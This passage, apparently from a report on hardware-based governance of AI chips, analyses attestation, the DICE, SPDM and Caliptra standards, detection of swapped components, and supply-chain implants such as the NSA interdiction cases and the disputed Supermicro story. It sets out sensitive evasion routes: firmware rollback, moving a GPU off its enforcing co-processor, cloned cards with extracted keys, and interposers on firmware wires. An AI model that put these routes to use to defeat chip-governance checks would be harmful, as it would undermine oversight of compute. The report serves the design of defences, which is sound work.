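| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding the GPU and host reports together | Swapping in another GPU's report | Reports signed with a stolen host key | Software changes |
| Fresh encryption values | Recognising repeated data | Replacing current data with an old copy | New processors, or less usable memory |
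| Integrity and replay checks | Altered or outdated data | Passive listening | New processors and slower memory |
| Keeping secrets on the die | Reading them from the board's wires | Glitches and firmware flaws | New chip designs |

**Binding reports** is the cheapest defense. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the Intel report, so that one signature covers both. Replacing the GPU report then invalidates the signature. But an attacker who has stolen the Intel key can sign a new combination, so binding would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack.

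Rezabek and colleagues bind the host's report to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. This stops an attacker from running the work on one machine and presenting TPM evidence from another. The method is slower, taking about 300 milliseconds with a TPM simulated in software and 550 with a discrete one. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. If the attacker owns the machine, using a discrete TPM would again leave the wires between the TPM and the processor exposed.

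**Fresh encryption values** address the leak itself. The processor would include in each encryption a number *N* that changes with every write, so that *C* = *E*(*K*, *A*, *N*, *D*) and the same data encrypts differently each time. Early versions of SGX did this but protected only a few hundred megabytes. A server may need to protect a terabyte or more, and storing and fetching a number for every block would slow it down. Intel has since dropped SGX from its consumer processors, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai.

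Software can imitate the effect on existing processors. Goodin reports that Chuang and colleagues suggest placing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data before encryption. Counters would then fill half of the protected memory, leaving 512 GB of each terabyte for data. A program could save space by doing this only for its most sensitive data, such as keys.

**Integrity checks** defend against active devices like the one in Battering RAM. The processor stores a check value with each block of memory and rejects data that does not match. But an old block with its old check value would still match, so the processor must also record which version is the latest, somewhere the attacker cannot roll back. Petrie's licensing design has the same problem with used licences and solves it by burning fuses. Intel told Goodin that full protection for memory would significantly raise the total cost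 of owning a server.

That objection is much weaker for a governance rule. A signing key, a usage meter and an anti-rollback counter take up kilobytes rather than terabytes, so they could stay on the die permanently. The expense comes from protecting everything a customer computes, which a licence check does not need. A verifier who wants proof of what a training run did would still face that expense.

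Moving secrets onto the die does not always protect them. The H100's identity key is in fuses that only its security hardware can read, which may be why the TEE.fail researchers borrowed an attestation report instead of forging one. AMD also keeps its attestation secrets in an on-die security processor, but attackers have now extracted them without touching the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how a flaw in firmware decryption let its authors run their own code on the security processor of AMD's Milan server chips. Because access controls on the fuses were weak, they could then read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

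Some Nvidia boards also keep part of their root of trust outside the die. Gu and colleagues identify the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware, as a controller made by Microchip. The GPU's own read-only code also checks the signature on the security processor's firmware, so an attacker who got forged firmware past the CEC would still have to get it past the GPU. But if only the CEC enforced a minimum version, an interposer might roll back the firmware by sending the CEC the current version and the GPU an older one with an equally valid signature. The GPU would need its own anti-rollback counter to detect this.

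## Swapped components and how a server checks its parts

Some Nvidia boards have a security co-processor, the CEC, that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts. A chipmaker could have the CEC enforce a governance rule as well. But if the GPU works without the CEC, the owner might get around the rule by replacing the CEC with a chip that approves everything, or by moving the GPU to a new board that has no CEC.

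The H100 may still work after such a move. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists the order in which the H100's security components start, based on a post by an engineer on Nvidia's developer forum. The list begins with the CEC "if present", which suggests that an H100 can start on a board without one. The GPU would still reject firmware without Nvidia's signature, but a rule that only the CEC enforced would no longer apply.

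CHIPS Alliance warns in its Caliptra specification that an attacker "with reasonable skill" can bypass the checks of a separate security chip on a board. One response is to put the root of trust and the rule on the GPU's own die. Another is to give every important part a key, so that a verifier detects when a part is missing or different.

### Altered boards on the second-hand market

Some people already alter GPU boards for money. For example, CMP 170HX cards have been sold with the components that Nvidia left off soldered on. Moving a GPU to another board is harder, because it requires a board designed for that GPU and a way to remove and resolder a large package without damaging it.

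Some unusual A100s on sale in China might be another example, but their origin is unclear. Tom's Hardware described cards with 124 working cores instead of the usual 108, and one version with 96 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. The 96 GB cards cost between $18,000 and $19,800, with no warranty or official driver support. They could be a workshop's product, test samples that left Nvidia's laboratory, or a special order for one customer. A reader who compared their device numbers with public databases thought they were early Nvidia prototypes.

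These cards are evidence that buyers will pay high prices for non-standard boards, but not that anyone has moved a GPU away from a co-processor that was enforcing a rule on it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says that Nvidia introduced an external firmware check with the A100's generation, but Tom's Hardware does not report whether the unusual cards had it.

The cost of moving a governed GPU to a new board would depend heavily on how many GPUs the workshop ruined. If it ruined one in 20, and each was worth $30,000, the losses would average $1,500 per attempt, on top of the cost of the new board and labour. An owner might accept that cost to free a GPU from the rule that governs it.

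### A key that depends on the firmware

A part needs a key that altered firmware cannot use. Many devices get one from a Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a small trusted function that runs before any other firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. When the device resets, DICE hashes the first firmware that will run after it.
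2. DICE combines this hash with a secret that is different in every device.
3. It blocks access to the secret until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and gives it the combined value.

If *UDS* is the unique device secret and *FMC* the first firmware, the combined value, *CDI*, is

*CDI* = HMAC(*UDS*, H(*FMC*)).

H is an ordinary hash, and HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key. The standard permits a simpler formula, H(*UDS* || H(*FMC*)), which joins the two values and hashes the result, but HMAC protects the secret better. The firmware then uses the *CDI* to generate its signing keys.

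Changing a single bit of the firmware changes H(*FMC*), and therefore the *CDI* and every key derived from it. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) explains that an attacker cannot work out the new *CDI* because only DICE can access the secret, and nobody can reverse the formula to find it. Altered firmware still gets a working key, but it differs from the genuine firmware's key.

Buhren and Krachenfels recommended this approach to AMD. A glitch might still defeat it. Courdesses used a laser to make the RP2350 hash the wrong program. On a device with DICE, a similar attack would give the attacker's firmware the genuine firmware's key.

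Most devices load their firmware in several stages, so designers repeat the calculation. In Caliptra, the first stage combines its own *CDI* with a hash of the second:

*CDI*₂ = HMAC(*CDI*₁, H(*second stage*)).

The first stage also signs a certificate for the second stage's key and includes the hash in it. It then passes *CDI*₂, but not *CDI*₁, to the second stage. A verifier who reads the certificates can see what ran at each stage. Caliptra's first calculation also includes whether debugging is on, so a chip with its debug port open has different keys from one with the port closed.

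The H100 similarly combines a secret in its fuses with measurements (hashes) of its firmware at each full reset to produce an attestation key. It then uses its permanent identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

The standard allows a manufacturer to update DICE through a secure process, and because DICE does not measure itself, such an update would not normally change the *CDI*. A verifier therefore has to trust whoever controls those updates. Genuine firmware can also leak its *CDI* through a bug. An owner who obtained the *CDI* of governed firmware could run something else on the chip and still sign reports that the governed firmware was running. Fixing the bug would change the firmware and so produce a new key, but this helps only if the verifier stops accepting the old version.

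### How a part answers a challenge

Parts from different makers need a common way to present their keys and measurements. Many use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. The component that asks the questions is the requester, and the one that answers is the responder. An exchange has four main elements:

1. **Certificate.** The responder sends a chain of certificates that links its key to its maker.
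2. **Fresh challenge.** The requester sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
3. **Signed measurements.** The responder signs its measurements together with the nonce. An old recording would contain the wrong number.
4. **Encrypted session.** The two sides agree on a secret key and use it to protect the messages that follow.

On an H100, the chain has five certificates. Two come from the GPU, for its attestation key and its permanent identity. The driver supplies the other three, for the Nvidia unit that issued the identity, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the five.

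According to Nertney, the nonce is at least 128 bits long. Nvidia's remote attestation service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second report from the same device if it contains the same nonce. But each copy of the service keeps its own record, so a different copy could accept the repeated nonce. A verifier should therefore also check that the report contains the nonce the verifier just sent.

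The encrypted session prevents an owner from replacing a genuine part after it has answered the challenge. The replacement would not have the session key, so it could not read messages or send valid ones. The H100 negotiates this key before the rest of the exchange, while the driver is starting the GPU, but the user can wait until the report passes before marking the GPU ready for work. A reset erases the key, so a replacement GPU would have to go through the whole exchange itself.

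The session protects only the two components at its ends, which on the H100 are the GPU and the driver in the customer's virtual machine. If the owner controls the virtual machine, a remote regulator gains nothing from that session and has to set up its own with the GPU. A relayed report could still come from a GPU in another server.

### Comparing the measurements

A valid signature shows which device produced the measurements, but to tell whether the firmware is acceptable, the verifier has to compare its hash with a list of approved hashes. Nvidia publishes its approved hashes in signed files called reference integrity manifests.

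*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the comparison for the H100. The attestation report identifies the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the board. The verifier downloads the matching files, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares each measurement in the report with the permitted values. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

This procedure catches altered firmware but not necessarily old firmware, because the report determines which files the verifier downloads. If an owner rolls back to a version without a licence check, the report identifies the old version, the verifier downloads the matching file, and every measurement matches. Nvidia can prevent this by cancelling the certificate on the old file, since its attestation service rejects files with cancelled certificates. A regulator could also set its own minimum version and reject anything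 older, even if the measurements match.

Nvidia's service also lets users apply their own policy after the comparison. Nertney gives the example of a verifier who knows why certain measurements differ and accepts the device anyway. This is convenient for a company checking its own servers, but for a governed chip, the regulator would have to set the policy. Otherwise, the owner could approve a mismatch that reveals an evasion.

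Even a matching hash does not prove that the firmware enforces the rule, just as Nvidia's signature on the faulty RTX 3060 driver did not. To check that, an independent reviewer would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces firmware with the listed hash.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of circuits and firmware that chipmakers can build into their chips. It provides ready-made versions of DICE and the functions a chip needs to answer SPDM requests. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and Nvidia joined soon afterwards, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. The four companies now decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so three can overrule the fourth, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

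| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Device identity, firmware measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes and faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Secure boot, firmware recovery, a second processor for the chipmaker's own firmware, and signatures designed to resist quantum computers |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange, more protection against leaks through signals such as power use, and key management for encrypted drives |
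| 2.2 | Presented in October 2026 | Start-up firmware over USB and more extensive design tests |

The difference between versions 1 and 2 matters most for a governed chip. Version 1 records the firmware that the rest of the chip loads and reports it accurately, but other circuits control whether it runs. Version 2 can also check that firmware and block it. A chip with version 1 might therefore report to a verifier that its licence check was missing and still keep working.

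Caliptra is small enough that silicon area is a poor reason to leave such a block out of an AI chip. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) puts the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists another 585 KB of memory. At roughly four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, the gates and memory together come to about 35 million transistors, or about 0.04% of the number in an H100.

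Some products already include Caliptra. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server control chips. ServeTheHome photographed a board with ASPEED's AST2700, a baseboard management controller that includes Caliptra. TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay* lists version 2.0 as part of the security of Microsoft's Azure cloud but doesn't identify the chips that contain it. CHIPS Alliance reports commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. None of these sources names an AI GPU already on sale with Caliptra.

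Pressure from customers could change that. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller they buy. A regulator could make a similar demand, and chipmakers would already have a commercial reason to meet it.

A regulator could also adapt Caliptra's firmware signing, which requires two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. The chip can store a hash of the owner's public key in fuses, and will then reject firmware that lacks the owner's signature. If the regulator's key replaced the owner's, the vendor could not release firmware for a governed chip without the regulator's agreement. However, Caliptra 2.1 supports transferring ownership to a new key, so the chip would have to prevent its actual owner from doing so.

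Openness helps with the problem of proprietary firmware and would partly meet Petrie and colleagues' demand for an open-source guarantee processor. Microsoft and its partners publish the code, tests and results with each release, and outside firms check parts of the design mathematically. But a published design does not prove that a particular chip contains it unaltered, or guarantee that the chip resists glitching. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures but leaves physical protections to each chipmaker.

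### Six keys in one switch tray

A large AI system has many parts that need checking. Nvidia's GB200 NVL systems put GPUs in some trays of a rack and the switches that connect them in others. Nvidia's attestation documentation lists six sources of signed measurements in a single switch tray:

| Source of the signature | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller's root of trust | Management controller firmware | SPDM |
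| FPGA's root of trust | Configuration of the FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits | SPDM |
| Tray processor's root of trust | Start-up firmware | SPDM |
| First NVSwitch root of trust | Switch firmware | SPDM |
| Second NVSwitch root of trust | Switch firmware | SPDM |
| TPM | Operating system loaders and some start-up settings | Signed TPM report |

All six have certificates from Nvidia and use the same hash and signature methods. The five SPDM responders are external roots of trust, which Nvidia's glossary of attestation terms distinguishes from internal ones built into a device. Each responder measures its own firmware and two memory chips that hold the firmware of the component it protects.

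An outside verifier gets reports from these five through the management controller. It can also get them through the tray's operating system, which is the only route to the TPM's report. A compromised management controller cannot alter a signed report, but it could omit one. It also supplies the list of components that the verifier can query, so the verifier needs an independent list of the components that should be there.

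A remote verifier should always supply its own nonce. The nonce is optional when a user requests a report through the tray's operating system, and the management controller generates one if the user doesn't supply it. An owner who controls the management controller could therefore choose the nonce in advance and collect the report before changing the firmware.

The external design has another weakness. The security chip's signature covers the contents of the memory beside it but does not prove which switch chip is using that firmware. An owner might replace the switch and leave its root of trust in place. If the key were on the switch's own die, the key and the switch would be much harder to separate.

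### Three replacement network cards

Suppose a rule limits how fast a server can exchange data with others, to prevent its use in large training runs, and the server's network card enforces the limit. The owner then replaces the card. A verifier can run the three SPDM checks and then consult a platform certificate, a signed list of the parts the server had when it left the factory.

| Check | Genuine card of the same model | Another card with altered firmware | Clone without a genuine key |
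|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's certificate | Passes | Passes | Passes if the clone has a copied certificate |
| Fresh challenge | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| Reference measurements | Passes | **Fails** | No valid measurements to compare |
| Platform certificate | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes if the copied certificate came from the original card |

A genuine replacement card passes every check on the card itself, because nothing is wrong with it. Only the platform certificate shows that it is not the original. If the replacement enforces the same limit as the original, the swap does no harm by itself, but the verifier should find out where the original went.

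**The altered card** has a real identity, so its certificate is valid and it can answer the challenge. Secure boot should stop it from running altered firmware. If the owner bypasses secure boot, the measurements reveal the change. The platform certificate would also expose a card swapped in from elsewhere, but it would not expose the original card with new firmware, because that card's identity would still match.

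**The clone** can copy anything public, including a serial number and a certificate, but it cannot sign the nonce without the private key. If the attacker has extracted a real card's key, perhaps by glitching, the clone passes the challenge and can sign false measurements. The verifier might then detect it only if two cards used the same identity. A cheap clone might not support SPDM at all, so the verifier must treat a missing response as a failure. A server that accepts older cards without keys for compatibility would also accept this clone.

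How well a platform certificate exposes a swapped component depends on what it records about each part. If it lists serial numbers, a clone can report the right one, whereas if it lists the hash of each part's identity certificate, a replacement has to prove that it holds the matching key. Supermicro, a server maker, advertises signed certificates and device identities for its components, with checks from motherboard manufacture to server production. A regulator relying on such a scheme would need to know which components have keys.

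The same reasoning applies to a GPU that an owner has moved to a new board. The GPU is genuine and its own measurements match, so only a comparison with the list of parts shows that its old co-processor is missing. In an ordinary data centre, the owner's software would make that comparison and could ignore the result. A remote verifier could make it instead, but might receive answers from parts that are no longer in the same server.

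A safer design would have the GPU make the check. The maker could record the co-processor's identity in the GPU's fuses, and the GPU would not work until that co-processor answered a fresh challenge. An owner could move the old co-processor to the new board, but the rule would still apply. The drawback is that a failed co-processor would disable an expensive GPU until someone with the right authority paired it with a new one.

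### Parts that cannot answer

Resistors, capacitors, connectors and cables have no processor or key, so they cannot take part in SPDM. Simple voltage regulators usually cannot either. An owner preparing a glitching attack can alter a board's power circuit, as Bittner and colleagues did with the Tegra X2, without changing any certificate or measurement. Nertney suggests that makers' checks give buyers confidence that any meaningful change to hardware during shipping would be detected. The checks he describes support that confidence for firmware and for chips with keys, but not for the rest of the board.

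Caliptra 2.0 extends the project's scope to memory modules, power supplies and disk drives, so these parts may also gain identities. A key in a memory module would let a server detect a replacement module, but not necessarily an interposer beneath the original one, because the interposer could pass the module's responses through unchanged.

### Trust in the factory

Every certificate in these examples depends on the maker's certificate authority, the unit that signs device identities. If it certified a key stored outside any chip, whoever held that key could imitate a genuine part. A government could order a maker to do this, and a dishonest employee might do it for money. Neither the challenge nor the platform certificate would reveal the imitation if the false identity were on the server's original list.

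How a maker creates the keys also matters. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns a private identity key into each H100 and destroys all copies during manufacture. This implies that copies exist outside the chip for a time, and a verifier cannot confirm that none survived. Caliptra 2.0 can generate its secret with a random number generator inside the chip, so fewer machines and people have access to it. It also permits the older method of supplying the secret from outside equipment.

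A secret made inside the chip still needs a certificate, and CHIPS Alliance describes how an attacker on the production line could exploit Caliptra 1.0 by intercepting the chip's certificate request and substituting one for the attacker's own key. Version 2.0 protects the request against alteration. CHIPS Alliance also asks vendors to consider whether their equipment could put the same secret into several devices, which would give them all the same identity.

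Caliptra lets a buyer add another secret after delivery by burning random data into fuses. The chip combines this with its factory secret to produce a new identity, so someone who stole only the factory secret cannot reproduce it. An inspector could supervise this step when registering a governed chip. The first registration must still be secure, because a thief with the factory secret could try to register a false identity in the chip's place. If the owner later burned more fuses, the identity would change again and no longer match the register.

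CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a more flexible method, a specification for installing an operator's own certificates over SPDM, which Google and AMD engineers were to present in October. The device creates a new key and proves that the key belongs to the same hardware as its original identity. The developers expect SPDM 1.5 to include this method, and device makers can already use it through custom messages. Two rival states could each install a certificate in the same chip, so that neither had to rely on the other's list of genuine parts. Both would still have to trust the maker when they first identified the chip.

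### Repairs

Platform certificates go out of date because data centres constantly replace failed parts. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, with 30 identifiable parts in each server. If 3% of the parts fail every year, the owner would replace 1,125 a year, or about three a day. A verifier who treated every change as evasion would soon ignore the alarms, but the certificate's parts list is no use if the verifier accepts every change.

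The owner could instead report each repair, and the server's maker or an inspector could sign an amendment to the platform certificate. Random inspections would discourage false reports. Checking 5% of the repairs in this example would take about 56 inspections a year. If an inspection always exposed a dishonest swap, an owner who made 100 of them would have a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, while one who made ten would have a 60% chance. This level of inspection would deter an owner from trying to free a large part of the cluster, but not from trying to free a few servers.

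Inspectors would also need to see the removed parts. An owner could declare a working GPU broken, install a certified replacement, and use the "broken" one elsewhere. The server's list would be correct after the repair. To prevent this, the verifier could require the owner to return each failed GPU to its maker or destroy it in front of a witness before the replacement's certificate took effect.

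## Tampering in transit and implants on the board

A platform certificate reveals a missing or replaced part, but not an extra one. A hardware trojan can be a small device soldered beside a memory chip. It has no key, and no verifier will request one from it. If it relays the genuine parts' responses unchanged, the checks on those parts still succeed. Someone could add it at the board factory, in the owner's workshop, or by interdiction, which means intercepting equipment on its way to the customer to alter it.

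### The NSA's intercepted shipments

The best evidence of interdiction is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), from a staff newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the newsletter, the agency diverted servers, routers and other network devices to a secret location. Staff there installed "beacon implants", which later contact the agency over the network, then repacked the devices and sent them on. The NSA counted these operations among the most productive run by its hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, because they gave it access to networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

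Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter in May 2014. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) reproduced the newsletter's photograph of a team opening a Cisco router. According to Greenwald (2014, *Glenn Greenwald*), the agency resealed the devices with a factory seal, so an intact seal gave the customer no assurance.

At least one implant worked. After several months, a beacon called back from a device that the NSA knew was bound for Syria's state telecoms company. The device was meant for the internet backbone, but it also gave the NSA access to the company's mobile network, according to a fuller version of the text quoted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). The passage does not name the device's manufacturer.

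The newsletter does not give the number of altered shipments or explain how the implants worked. One caption mentions a "load station" that implants a beacon, which suggests that staff loaded altered software rather than soldering on a chip. According to Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, the company reviewed the newsletter and found no specific products, techniques or new vulnerabilities in it. Cisco therefore had nothing to repair. Its chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses. Decoy addresses might fool someone watching parcels, but not an agency that can read the order records.

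### What the ANT catalogue offered

In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published 49 pages of an NSA catalogue of surveillance tools, known as the ANT catalogue. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Three entries from NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) show the range:

| Item | Where it goes | What it does | Price | Status in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIREWALK | Inside a network socket | Reads and injects network traffic, and relays it by radio | $537,000 for 50 | Prototype |
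| IRONCHEF | An HP server's start-up code, with an added hardware device | Reinstalls spying software that someone has removed | $0 | Ready for immediate delivery |
| JETPLOW | The firmware of Cisco firewalls | Restores spying software each time the firewall starts | $0 | "Widely deployed" |

A catalogue entry proves only that the NSA had designed a tool or planned to. The status lines are some evidence of which tools were available or in use, because the agency wrote them for its own staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. For example, they mark one phone implant as released but never deployed, and several firewall implants as already in use. They do not name any targets. The newsletter describes an operation and its result, but does not link it to any item in the catalogue.

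The three entries also differ in how well they would scale. FIREWALK cost $10,740 a unit, so fitting one to each of 1,250 servers would have cost about $13.4 million, excluding installation. JETPLOW needed no extra hardware, and the NSA could copy it for nothing. IRONCHEF's price of $0 presumably excludes its hardware device. The entries the NSA described as deployed on many targets were firmware changes, which an attacker would probably prefer wherever a device accepts unsigned code. Secure boot has since made such changes harder, which makes added hardware more attractive.

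The NSA kept some of the hardware deniable by using common components that nobody could trace to the agency. One example is GODSURGE, which attaches to a debugging port in Dell servers (The Register, 2013). The manufacturers may not have known about the implants. In *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit*, Schneier (2013) quotes *Der Spiegel*, which saw nothing in the documents to suggest that the manufacturers had helped.

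These tools spread beyond states. DEF CON's *NSA Playset* (2015) describes an open-hardware version of GODSURGE that hobbyists presented at a hacker conference twenty months after the catalogue appeared. As with Kate's attack on the mining cards, knowing that the attack was possible made it much easier to repeat.

### Bloomberg's claims about Supermicro

The NSA documents describe alterations to chosen shipments. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged tampering on a much larger scale, in which Chinese agents had added spy chips to server boards during manufacture. The boards came from Supermicro, a Californian company that now also sells AI servers. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found the chip in 2015 and that Apple was among the companies that had received such boards. EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018) quotes Bloomberg's description of the chip as "not much bigger than a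 grain of rice" and not part of the board's design. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and included current and former national security officials. Krebs (2018) noted the day after the story appeared that no other account corroborated it.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the Bloomberg story outright. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called it "100 percent a lie". The head of the US Department of Homeland Security said the department had no evidence to support the article, and the Director of National Intelligence said he had seen no evidence of tampering with Supermicro products. The NSA said it was "befuddled". Supermicro (2021) collected these statements in a rebuttal. Schneier (2018) reports in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also rejected the story.

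Supermicro then paid for an outside examination. A source cited by Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, said the investigations firm Nardello carried it out. The investigators tested a sample of boards that included the type Bloomberg had pictured, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer ones. Supermicro (2018) told its customers that the investigators had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware".

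That result is evidence against large-scale tampering but does not rule out a few altered boards. Supermicro did not say how many boards the investigators tested. If one board in 1,000 carried an implant, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time, and the investigators would need to test about 3,000 boards for a 95% chance of finding an implant.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with three incidents, which Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) summarises:

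- In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that handle start-up.
- In 2014 Intel found that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies that Chinese agents had hidden an extra chip on one manufacturer's servers.

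Only the third case involves an added chip. Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story* also attributes the 2010 case to "secret chips," but Vumetric's more specific account describes altered code in chips that belonged on the board.

The sourcing was broader this time. According to the passage quoted in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021), fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Supermicro had been under federal scrutiny, including an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012. However, an investigation does not establish that a chip existed, and several people briefed on the same suspicion are not independent evidence of one. Hackett (2021) remained sceptical in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*.

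Supermicro again denied everything and said no government agency had ever contacted it about such an investigation. The lack of contact carries little weight, since the FBI would be unlikely to warn a company whose staff it was secretly monitoring. The NSA's reply to Bloomberg matters more. The agency said it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg described, or the response to it, "ever occurred". Supermicro did acknowledge that an Intel employee had once raised a question it could not verify, and that it had replaced the old update site with a more secure one. Those remarks are consistent with the 2014 story but do not confirm it.

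Nobody has publicly examined a Supermicro board with an added spy chip. Schneier argued in 2018 that if agents had put chips on boards in large numbers, someone would have published a photograph by then, and that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. The first argument is even stronger eight years later. The public evidence supports a long-running official concern about Supermicro's supply chain, and perhaps some incidents involving firmware or updates, but not the claim of mass hardware implants, so a regulator should not cite that claim as a precedent.

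### Why the management controller is a natural target

A chip the size of a grain of rice has room for little code and no large antenna, so to do anything useful it has to take over a more capable component. The baseboard management controller is a good target because it runs whenever the server has power, even if the main processors are off, and often has its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, install software and update firmware, so whoever controls it can do much the same.

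The controller's firmware usually sits in a separate memory chip on the board. Only a few wires connect the two, and the data on them is normally unencrypted. A device on those wires can therefore change a small part of the firmware or its settings as the controller reads them, and the controller then carries out the rest of the attack.

The security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated this kind of attack on a Supermicro board in December 2018, two months after Bloomberg's first article. He needed physical access to the board to attach a device to the connection between the management controller and its memory. The device altered data passing between the two, which let him run commands of his choice on the controller. The attack could work without changing what was stored on the memory chip.

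In 2019, Monta Elkins opened a small Cisco firewall and soldered on a chip about 5 mm across, using equipment that cost less than $200. When the firewall started, the chip imitated an administrator working at the machine and used the password recovery function to create a new account, which would let an outsider control the firewall remotely. Secure boot would not have stopped him, because the firewall was running its genuine firmware. Cisco had built the recovery function for someone with physical access, just as NIST's draft guidelines allowed such a person to roll back firmware.

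Both demonstrations show that an implant of this kind is feasible and cheap, but they are not evidence that China planted one. Wired's article on Elkins's work, as quoted in Slashdot's *Invisible Hardware Hacks Allowing Full Remote Access Cost Pennies*, also noted that no later reporting had affirmed Bloomberg's central premise.

An implant that took over the management controller would have less power over a governed GPU, because it could block the GPU's signed messages but not forge them. If the rule and its keys are on the GPU's die and the GPU stops when its messages don't get through, the owner gains little from such an implant.

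### Searching a board

To find an implant, an inspector needs something to compare the board with, and each method of comparison has a gap:

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with design files | Parts and connections that the design does not include | A trojan that someone put in the design |
| Optical imaging | Added, missing or moved parts on the surface | Devices inside connectors or under other parts |
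| X-ray imaging | Devices inside connectors, under chips or between board layers | Altered contents of a chip that looks normal |
| Electrical measurement | Extra load or delay on a wire | Effects smaller than the normal variation between boards |
| Firmware comparison | Changed code in a memory chip | Devices that alter the code after it leaves the memory |

A visual check would miss FIREWALK because it looked like an ordinary network socket. An X-ray might expose it, especially if the inspector could compare the image with one of a genuine socket. But large heat sinks and dense layers of copper make an AI server harder to X-ray than a small router, and an inspector might have to take the server apart first.

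Hudson's device shows why an inspector should not rely on firmware comparison. An inspector who removed the memory chip and read it directly would find the correct firmware, because the device changes the data on the wires. Asking the management controller for a copy instead would mean relying on the part under suspicion.

Electrical tests need to focus on individual wires. An eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so an implant that used 10 milliwatts would add one part in a million to its consumption, far too little to notice. The same implant might measurably change the resistance or timing of the wire it sits on, unless it replaced a component of similar value.

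Design files come from the maker, whom the verifier may not trust. Manufacturers also substitute equivalent components and revise boards during production, so many differences between a board and its design file will be innocent. An inspector needs the file for the board's exact revision, and preferably several boards of the same batch from different places.

Supermicro's letter lists optical, visual, electrical and functional tests, and comparison with the design, but the company does all of this during manufacture, before any interdiction in transit. A customer would have to repeat the tests on delivery, and a verifier worried about tampering by the owner would have to repeat them once the server was in use. A seal with a random pattern, which the maker photographs before shipping, would be harder to reproduce than the factory seals the NSA replaced, but it would protect the server only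 until delivery.

Inspecting every server this closely would be impractical. If a full inspection took one team two days, that team would need about ten working years to inspect a cluster of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, but only 60 working days to inspect a random sample of 30 servers.

### Trackers in server shipments

US authorities have also hidden devices in AI hardware. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the authorities had placed location trackers in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. People in the supply chain told Reuters that the shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but in at least one case they were also inside the servers.

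A tracker like this is much simpler than an NSA implant and does not need access to the server's data. It has helped investigators follow particular shipments, but it is a poor basis for governing chips. It reports only its own location, so anyone who finds it can leave it in a warehouse in Malaysia while the server continues to China. According to Reuters, some resellers were already checking diverted servers for trackers.

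The trackers work only while smugglers do not know which shipments contain them. A governed chip, by contrast, has to enforce its rule against an owner who knows about the rule and has studied it. Secret trackers also give honest buyers a reason to open and search American servers, and a buyer who finds an unexplained device cannot easily tell whether it does anything besides report a location.

### China's questions about the H20

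China had raised a similar suspicion two weeks earlier about a chip, the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator pointed to calls from US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May.

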